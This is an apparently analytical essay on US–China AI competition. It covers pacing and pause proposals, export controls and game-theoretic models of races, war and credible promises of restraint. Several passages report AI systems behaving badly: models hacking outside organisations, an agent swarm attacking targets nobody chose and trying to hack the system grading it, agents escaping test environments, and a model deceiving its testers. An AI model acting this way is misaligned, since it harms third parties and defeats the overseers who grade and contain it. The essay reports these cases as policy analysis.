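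Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They expect a ban on superintelligence to be easier to check, since a project would need the largest data centres, and easier to accept, since no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They admit that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to spot. A company can also train its next model in the same data centre that serves its customers, which makes a forbidden project look much like ordinary business.

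### Resilience and riding out the race

Some strategists would rather make the leader harder to hurt than limit what it builds. In one such plan, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would use new capabilities with restraint. It would also watch foreign AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes dispersing and hardening data centres, protecting infrastructure such as power and water, and preserving the ability to retaliate.

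Mazarr disagrees most sharply with Hendrycks and Khoja about hardening. Mazarr argues that a laboratory nobody can destroy gives nobody a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation, because it takes away the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. China could live with a well-protected American laboratory if it was confident that the laboratory's work couldn't give the United States a monopoly. Otherwise, under Mazarr's plan, China would have to give up its best leverage as the weaker side in return for a promise.

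*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This doesn't require an agreement with China, so the objection about cheating doesn't apply. But it would do little to reassure China, which might not be able to tell a defence against new weapons from an attempt to neutralise its nuclear missiles. The strategy also doesn't limit how much power a successful AI project would give the people running it.

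In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen make "the case for restraint", by which they mean fewer military commitments abroad rather than restraint in AI development. They want more investment in AI at home and lighter regulation of it. But they question the fear behind the race, because they think nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and that a Chinese lead would matter only if it was large enough to threaten the American homeland.

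### Comparing three policies

This example uses invented numbers to show how the arguments interact. Suppose the leader values its own victory at 100, mutual restraint at 80 and the rival's victory at 20. A disaster (war or loss of control) is worth 0 and has a 10 per cent chance if either country races.

If the leader races, the rival races too, and barring disaster, the leader wins 75 per cent of the time. If the leader holds back, there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival does too. If the rival races anyway, a leader who never responds wins only 25 per cent of the time. A leader who holds back only as long as the rival does has a 75 per cent chance of catching the rival's cheating early. If it does, it resumes racing and has a 70 per cent chance of winning.

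Racing is worth 72 to the leader, which is 75 plus 5, minus a tenth of that total for the risk of disaster. Holding back alone is worth 67, and holding back only if the rival does is worth 74. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| | Race | Hold back alone | Hold back if the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 72 | 67 | **74** |
| Victory is worth 90 | 65 | 66 | **73** |
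| Victory is worth 110 | **79** | 67 | 76 |
| Chance of disaster is 5% | **76** | 67 | 75 |
| Rival holds back 50% of the time | **72** | 58 | 70 |
| Leader catches 25% of cheating | **72** | 67 | 69 |

The result depends most on the value of victory. Changing it by a tenth moves the gap between racing and conditional restraint by about five points, while the same proportional change in any of the three percentages moves it by less than two. Conditional restraint is the best policy if victory is worth less than about 104, and racing is best above that. Holding back alone is never best, though it beats racing if victory is worth less than about 91. A government that expects victory to endanger its own constitution should assign victory a lower value.

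In this example, fear of a Chinese victory is not by itself a reason to race. Racing gives the rival a 22.5 per cent chance of winning, while conditional restraint gives it about 11 per cent, because the rival can't win if both sides hold back. This holds as long as the rival has at least a 40 per cent chance of holding back. Dodge and Hochberg would put that chance close to zero, in which case racing is better for any leader who prefers its own victory to its rival's.

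## Whether restraint for fear of accidents also eases rivalry

A leader may slow down because it fears losing control of what it builds, which has little to do with its rivals. The best-known American calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from people with this fear. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations. A slowdown of this kind would make China safer from a runaway American AI, though it is much less clear that China would be safer from the United States itself.

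### A danger that both sides share

If a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could probably defeat its maker's too. Katzke and Futerman use this point to argue against racing, without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. The shared danger also makes a promise to go slowly easier to believe, because breaking it would endanger the country that made it. Passengers can likewise trust a pilot's promise not to fly through a thunderstorm without knowing the pilot's character, because the pilot is on the plane too.

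The Center for American Progress, a U.S. think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that talks on slowing AI need only self-interest on both sides, not trust. It suspects that the Chinese Communist Party feels in control of China's laboratories and worries more that investors will pressure an American company into rushing out a dangerous model. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power. This is a guess about the party's thinking, though Xi Jinping did say in a speech this year that AI must always stay under human control.

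A shared danger doesn't always slow anyone down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every racer, so it doesn't affect the choice between arriving first and arriving second, and they all race however large it would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms facing a common risk of disaster choose how fast to advance. The firms race if the risk is low but not if it is high. In practice, much depends on whether a country can lower the risk by slowing down. If it expects its rival to run the same risk a month later, it gains little by waiting.

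*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Safe systems that still threaten

Fear of accidents gives a leader reason to limit AI systems it can't control, but its rival is at least as worried about systems the leader can control and might use against it.

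| System | Does fear of accidents limit it? | Does it threaten the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents that break out of their test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable agents that automate AI research | Only until tests show they are safe | Yes |
| Reliable software that finds submarines | No | Yes |
| A medical model that deceives its testers | Yes | Barely |

Reliable agents that automate AI research matter most, since they could set off runaway growth.

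Restraint for fear of accidents also loses its justification at a bad time for the rival. An AI that may ignore its orders is a poor weapon, too unreliable for a disarming strike. Once researchers learn to control it, the leader no longer has a safety reason to hold back and has an advantage it can use. A leader that held back to avoid frightening its rival would instead have more reason to continue, because a more obedient AI would be more frightening.

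After their models hacked outside sites, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models, but the Center for American Progress reports that they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Pausing only until then may have been a reasonable response to accidents, but a rival could not have relied on the pauses.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because AI might improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. The letter didn't define how the pacing would work. More than 1,300 employees signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress.

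That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

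Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

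Amodei also thinks the United States could slow down without giving up its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes his essay's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

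Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, pace the frontier, and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills and considers the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

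In December Amodei was slightly more open to a pause. He would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred other ways of slowing progress, including regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

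There is also a safety argument for the export controls. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are careful to avoid, so slowing those projects could prevent accidents. But in a passage Bauschard quotes, he adds that even if the Chinese projects avoided accidents, they could "militarily dominate democracies". A Chinese official could raise the same concern about American laboratories. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei, in a 2024 essay, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

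### Beijing's response

China responded two days after the September essay. Its commerce ministry took it as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by wanting China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

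Stan observes that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But Beijing had some grounds for connecting the two. That same weekend, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also urged tighter export controls in July. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the fear of accidents was being used to justify an existing policy.

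These reactions are weak evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown without export controls, since Beijing objects to the controls anyway. A late August post by China's state broadcaster is more informative because, according to the Center for American Progress, many observers took it as a signal of China's conditions for talks. The broadcaster asked the two countries to separate a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". It also wanted the United States to investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. By this standard, Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a step in the right direction, but China would regard the chip controls as mere competition.

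### A model of a race

Amodei could answer Xiang's charge of contradiction by saying that American companies can be careful only if they are ahead. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports this, but also suggests another way to make the same care possible.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

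Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting another team win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

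*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. If there are two teams and *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*:

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

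The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

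Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the results of their formulas for all three cases, with *μ* set to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
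| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Information about capabilities also raises it, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability isn't always riskier than knowing only one's own, but in every row the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

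This finding seems to count against openness between rivals, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. One likely reason for the difference is that the teams in the 2013 model have no agreement to keep, so they learn only how close the race is. Two countries that had agreed to go slowly would each need information to check whether the other was complying.

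The formula *Δ*/*e* supports Amodei's view that a larger lead allows more caution. But chip controls may also make China more afraid of losing, which would raise *e*. If they doubled both the American lead and *e*, from 0.5 to 1 for example, American companies could be no more cautious than before. Halving *e* would improve safety as much as doubling the lead. So even a leader that cares only about accidents has a reason to convince its rival that losing the race would not mean subjugation.

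The number of teams matters in a similar way. Chip controls might reduce that number by pushing Chinese laboratories out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend encouraging teams to merge, which could also lower enmity.

The model leaves out a lot that matters between states. The race happens in a single round, so nobody can catch up, punish cheating or strike first. A disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. Enmity is a fixed number, while a real rival's fear would depend partly on what the leader did. The loser gets 1 − *e* whatever the winner does next, so it makes no difference in the model whether the winner keeps or breaks a promise of restraint.

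### A six-month pause

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, stops improving its systems for six months to work on safety, and then resumes at its old speed. The table shows its lead, in months of progress at normal speed, under three policies: the rival is free to catch up, the leader halves the rival's speed by cutting the rival's chip supply from the start, or both countries pause together.

| Leader's lead | Rival free to catch up | Rival's chips cut | Both pause |
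|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Month 6, end of pause | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Month 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Month 24 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

If the rival is free to catch up during the pause, the leader permanently gives up half its lead. If the leader cuts the rival's chip supply, its lead falls only from 12 months to nine, returns to 12 six months after it resumes, and then keeps growing. The nine-month figure understates the lead, because by the end of the pause the rival is moving at half speed and needs 18 months to reach the leader's position, up from 12 at the start. The leader's systems are also safer by then, and so easier to use.

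Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Cutting the rival's chip supply during a pause would make this worse, because the rival would be closest to the leader when the pause ended and would then fall steadily further behind. A rival willing to use sabotage or force would therefore have reason to do so before the leader resumed development.

A joint pause avoids this but keeps the rival in second place. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that makes second place permanent.

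The actual US lead in published models is about three months, so a six-month pause would leave the United States about three months behind if Chinese laboratories kept their present speed. This is why Amodei ties the length of any slowdown to the size of the lead.

Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing gives the United States more room to slow down than this. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does, use the rest for safety and security, and still extend its lead. Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind despite this disadvantage, so copying and distillation may be offsetting much of it. But Parrack also wants to use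 the slowdown to protect American laboratories from theft, which would make catching up harder. If this worked, American AI would become safer and China would fall further behind, so the slowdown would give Beijing more to fear from the United States.

### When a safety pause reassures

To reassure a rival, a pause would have to cover systems that are dangerous because they work, such as reliable agents that automate AI research. The leader also couldn't decide alone when to end it. If American companies could resume as soon as their own tests looked good, China would know only that the pause would end when American AI was ready to use. Tests that both countries had agreed on, or long notice before resuming, would give China more to rely on.

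The lead must not grow either. The simplest solution is to leave the rival free to catch up, but few American politicians would accept that. A leader that insisted on cutting the rival's chip supply could resume at half speed. In the example above, this would hold the lead at nine months of progress. Amodei's plan does badly on this condition because he wants the lead to widen.

The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States publish its research on controlling AI even if China does not, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans. If China had the same safety methods, American officials would have a weaker argument for holding it back to prevent accidents. But these methods would also make China's military systems more reliable.

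China would also have to believe that the fear is real. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it is. A costly pause would be better evidence of real fear than an essay, especially if the leader's companies lost customers to Chinese competitors as a result. But even if China believed the fear of accidents was sincere, it still wouldn't know what the United States would do with an AI it had learned to control. If the leader won't limit its lead, it has to make a separate promise about how it will use that lead.

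## Why a rival may not believe the promise

War may follow even if the leader sincerely promises not to overpower its rival and the rival knows the promise is sincere, because the leader will be stronger by the time it has to keep the promise.

### War without misunderstanding

War is so destructive that two sides would usually do better to agree at once to roughly the terms that fighting would bring. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identified two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do so.

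One reason a rival may not believe the promise is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

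The other cause is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims exactly. Suppose a leader and a rival dispute territory that yields benefits worth 1 a year. Both value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, so the territory is worth 10 in total. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war today, but from next year the leader's chance will be 80 per cent. Each side would lose benefits worth 1 by fighting, and the winner would keep the territory for good.

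If the rival attacks now, each side can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. Both would prefer to split the territory evenly forever, which is worth 5 to each. But next year the leader could get 7 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for less. That would leave the rival with at most 3, worth 2.7 today. Even if the leader gave the rival the whole territory this year, the rival would get only 3.7 by waiting, so it attacks.

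This reasoning comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which gives a general condition for such wars. Let *B* be the total value in dispute, *M*₁ and *M*₂ what the leader and the rival could each get by fighting, and *δ* the weight they put on next year. Peace breaks down when

*δM*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two countries save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2.

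The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent in equal steps over ten years, the left side would stay below zero throughout. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that the Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

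Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German leaders ran a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks fear of Russian power made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

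In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. A promise of restraint in use doesn't address this fear, because it protects only the rival's survival. Chinese leaders could fully believe that China would survive and still expect to lose every future dispute over Taiwan or trade.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state builds it. But superintelligence may not shift power that much between nuclear states. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear confrontations to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and a weaker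 country can win if it cares more about the outcome. If China could still destroy American cities, it would keep much of its bargaining power however good American AI became.

Fearon notes that a rising state may also gain by limiting its new strength, or transferring some of it to others, to avoid the attack. European powers that won territory were once expected to let their neighbours make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A leading AI power that restrains its development would likewise be limiting its new strength to avoid an attack.

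### Changes in power and in aims

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that a decisive advantage would make worse. The power shift problem is that penalties that look severe today may be trivial to a much stronger country. Suppose a country with an annual output of $30 trillion stakes $3 trillion, more than a month's output, on keeping its word. If AI then made its economy 20 times larger, it could earn the money back in under two days. Evidence about the country's past behaviour would also be less useful, because it comes from a time when other states could still resist.

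The type shift problem is that a country's aims can change before it has to keep its promise. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the people who made the promise may become more ambitious as dominance gets closer. Since nobody has ever held so much power, a rival has little evidence about how anyone would behave with it, and may assume the worst.

Fearon's commitment problem can arise even when a rival is certain that the same government will stay in office with the same aims, because the rival may still expect that government to drive a harder bargain once it is stronger. So a trustworthy president would help with the type shift problem but might not prevent a war.

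Better information about the leader's aims can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned more. China would have more reason to attack if it learned that American leaders intended to dominate it.

### Patell and Guest's model

Patell and Guest use a simple game to examine which promises a rival could believe. The leader is either aggressive, meaning it would gain from overpowering the rival, or restrained, meaning it would gain nothing. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only how likely each type is. The leader moves first by making a promise, and it loses *m* if it breaks that promise. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which ends the game. If the rival waits, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses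 whether to use it.

The table shows each side's payoffs. Each side loses *c* in a war, the rival loses *V*_B if the leader overpowers it, and an aggressive leader gains *V*_D by doing so.

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival starts a war | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| Rival waits and leader keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits and leader overpowers it | −*m* | *V*_D − *m* | −*V*_B |

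Patell and Guest assume that *V*_B is greater than *c*, so the rival would rather fight than certainly be overpowered. If the rival puts the chance of that at *p*, it expects to lose *pV*_B by waiting and *c* by fighting. It waits as long as

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjugation, it tolerates up to a 20 per cent chance of subjugation and attacks if the chance is higher. Patell and Guest derive this limit when they discuss changes of leadership, but it applies whatever the source of the danger.

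The rival may have three separate doubts about the danger. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the leader would then use it to overpower the rival. The chance of being overpowered is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, so the rival waits. Then suppose AI breakthroughs raise the first two figures to 90 per cent. The chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 32 per cent, and the rival attacks, even though its opinion of the leader's intentions hasn't changed.

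In the 12 per cent case, the leader can avoid war without a promise. In the 32 per cent case, a promise would prevent war if it cut the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would use its advantage from 40 per cent to just under 25 per cent. Even a rival certain that the leader would get the advantage would wait if this estimate fell to 20 per cent. This supports Patell and Guest's view that a promise can prevent war without being fully convincing. But the leader has to make the promise early enough, because breakthroughs could raise the other two figures quickly.

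The two governments may also disagree about these chances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. American officials might put the chances at 12 per cent while Chinese officials put them at 32.

The 20 per cent limit depends on invented costs. If the rival expected a preventive war to turn nuclear, *c* might be 80 and the limit would be 80 per cent.

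### Four kinds of cost

A leader can try to make its promise believable by attaching a cost to it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts such costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on its later actions.

| | The same whatever the leader does | Depends on whether the leader keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

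Most of Quek's examples involve threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend the host country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek estimates that maintaining such a base within NATO costs about $260 million a year. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. This was a reducible cost, because the evacuation would have been useful if war had come. A government ties its hands when it makes a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon.

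A leader can't make a promise of restraint credible through sunk costs, such as giving away money it can never recover. Suppose that war would cost the leader 20 and that an aggressive leader would gain 60 by overpowering the rival later. If the gift persuades the rival to wait, a restrained leader avoids a war, so it would give up to 20. An aggressive leader avoids the war and also gains the 60, so it would give up to 80. Any gift too large for the aggressive leader is also too large for the restrained one, so the rival can't tell them apart.

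Sunk costs can work better for threats than for promises of restraint, because a government that is willing to fight may accept costs that a bluffer would not. With a promise of restraint, a bluffer has more to gain than a sincere government does. Patell and Guest suggest that sunk costs may still help indirectly, because voters may resent a government that spends heavily on a promise and then breaks it.

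Installment costs have the same weakness. An aggressive leader would agree to pay them because it expects a larger reward later. They may be worse than sunk costs because, as Quek notes, the sender may be able to stop paying. If the leader owed its rival annual payments, it could cancel them by overpowering the rival, so the payments would give it another reason to do so.

Tying hands changes the leader's final choice. Once an aggressive leader has its advantage, it gets *V*_D − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it. It therefore keeps its word only if

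*m* ≥ *V*_D

If domination is worth 60 to the leader and the penalty for breaking the promise is 50, the leader gains 10 by breaking it. If the penalty is 70, the leader keeps it. Both types of leader will then make the same promise, so the rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to know because both would keep their word.

In this version of the model, a penalty just below *V*_D is no better than none. A real rival would be unsure how much the leader wanted to dominate it, so a smaller penalty could still help. Suppose half of the possible aggressive leaders value domination at 60 and the other half at 200. A penalty of 100 would restrain the first half, which would cut the chance of subjugation in the earlier example from 32 per cent to 16 per cent, below the rival's limit of 20 per cent.

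Staking its reputation is the most familiar way for a government to commit itself to a promise, but the harm to its reputation may not be enough to deter it from breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a country that dominated the world might not care. Fearon makes a related point about two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't protect either of them, because whoever was shot would be unable to retaliate.

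The leader could take on a reducible cost, which doesn't depend on reputation, by handing over assets that it would get back only by keeping its word. Again, *m* must be at least *V*_D, so the assets would have to be worth at least as much to the leader as domination, and the leader would have to be unable to seize them once it was dominant. The leader also takes a risk, because in Patell and Guest's version it loses the assets if the rival attacks anyway. In Quek's survey experiments on threats, reducible costs were the only kind that improved credibility even when they were small.

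Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment could change states' incentives when their survival is at stake. That may be too pessimistic here, because *m* has to exceed the leader's gain, which could be far smaller than the rival's loss. A country that AI had already made enormously rich might gain little by ruling a billion hostile people. Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger if the leader fears its rival will eventually catch up and threaten it.

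Patell and Guest consider a version of this fear in which an aggressive leader loses *r* if it leaves its advantage unused. Such a leader keeps its promise only if the penalty *m* is at least *V*_D + *r*. If *V*_D is 60 and *r* is 30, the penalty has to be at least 90. With a penalty of 90, an aggressive leader would lose 30 by making the promise, whether it kept it or broke it, but only 20 by fighting a war now. It would therefore refuse to make the promise, and the rival could infer its type from the refusal. The case is odd because the leader would prefer an immediate war to a peace in which it couldn't dominate.

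### Changing the assumptions

In their appendix on changing aims, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained leader might become aggressive before the promise falls due. They conclude that the rival attacks despite the promise if the chance of this is above *c*/*V*_B. But this leaves out their earlier result that even an aggressive leader keeps its word when *m* is at least *V*_D. A change of leaders matters only if the new ones would gain more than *m* by breaking the promise.

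Suppose a leader loses 70 by breaking the promise. A new president who values domination at 100 would still gain by breaking it, although one who values it at 60 would not. The penalty should therefore be large enough to deter the most aggressive leader who might plausibly take office. A new president might also care less about breaking a promise that someone else made, which would lower *m*.

The longer the promise has to last, the more likely it is to be broken. If each new administration has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to break it despite the penalty, the chance that at least one of four will want to is about 19 per cent, just under the rival's limit. With five administrations it is about 23 per cent. A promise that had to last for ever would almost certainly fail, but a rival who expected to catch up within ten years would need it to last only that long.

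The model also assumes that a preventive attack always works. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that after a failed attack the leader is as likely to overpower the rival as before. Attacking then costs the rival *c* plus (1 − *s*)*pV*_B, and waiting still costs *pV*_B. The rival waits if

*p* ≤ *c*/(*sV*_B)

If the attack has an even chance of success, the limit doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, and a rival who puts the probability of subjugation at 32 per cent no longer attacks. If the chance of success is 20 per cent or less, attacking is never better than waiting. A failed attack might also make the leader more vengeful, which would be another reason to wait.

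This change is probably realistic, given Mazarr's doubts about a non-nuclear attack. Using nuclear weapons would raise *s* but also make the war far more destructive, so the limit might still be high.

Another assumption makes peace look too easy, namely that the rival loses nothing if the leader gains its advantage and keeps its word. Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears that kind of peace. Suppose the rival is certain that the leader will get its advantage, and would lose 10 by living beside so strong a country even if the leader kept its promise. The limit then falls from 20 per cent to 11. If the rival would lose more than 20 in that peace, it attacks even if it completely believes the promise. The leader would then have to offer something more, such as a share of the wealth that AI created or guarantees about particular disputes.

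The rival in the model can only wait or fight. A real rival could also sabotage the leader's laboratories or race to catch up. Suppose either action brings the rival a loss of 5 but halves its chance of being subjugated. The table shows the rival's expected loss under each policy, with the smallest in bold.

| Chance of subjugation if it waits | Wait | Sabotage or race | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 7.5 | 20 |
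| 12% | 12 | **11** | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | **17.5** | 20 |
| 32% | 32 | 21 | **20** |

With these numbers, the rival goes to war only if the chance is above 30 per cent, up from 20 in the original model. But it waits quietly only if the chance is below 10 per cent. At 12 per cent, for example, it turns to sabotage or racing, where the original model predicted peace. So a leader who wants to prevent sabotage and racing as well as war has to make a more convincing promise.

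The table leaves out the later effects of sabotage, which could escalate into war, and of racing, which could lead to a shared disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It includes the size of the gap between them because the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Racing could also make the leader less trustworthy. If the rival was about to catch up, the leader might see this as its last chance to use its advantage, so *r* would rise and a penalty that had been large enough might become too small.

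## Limiting what is built

Once a leader has a decisive advantage, it can immediately break a promise about how it will use it. Breaking a promise not to build the system that would provide that advantage takes longer, because the leader first has to train the system and put it to work. In the meantime, its rival is still strong enough to respond. A promise not to build therefore avoids much of the power shift problem, as long as the rival notices the violation in time.

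The table lists the main ways to make such a promise, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Cost of leaving | If the rival doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | The government or company that makes it | Embarrassment | The leader loses its lead or drops the pledge |
| Conditional pledge | Both sides, informally | The rival resumes too | The leader resumes |
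| Domestic law | Companies, and the state if the law covers it | A public repeal | The leader is at a disadvantage until it changes the law |
| Treaty | Member states, and companies through domestic law | Whatever the other members will inflict | Sanctions, force or collapse |
| Shared laboratory | Both states, for the work they put into it | The partner's researchers, money and perhaps chips | The leader has shared its best work with a cheat |

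### Pledges and laws

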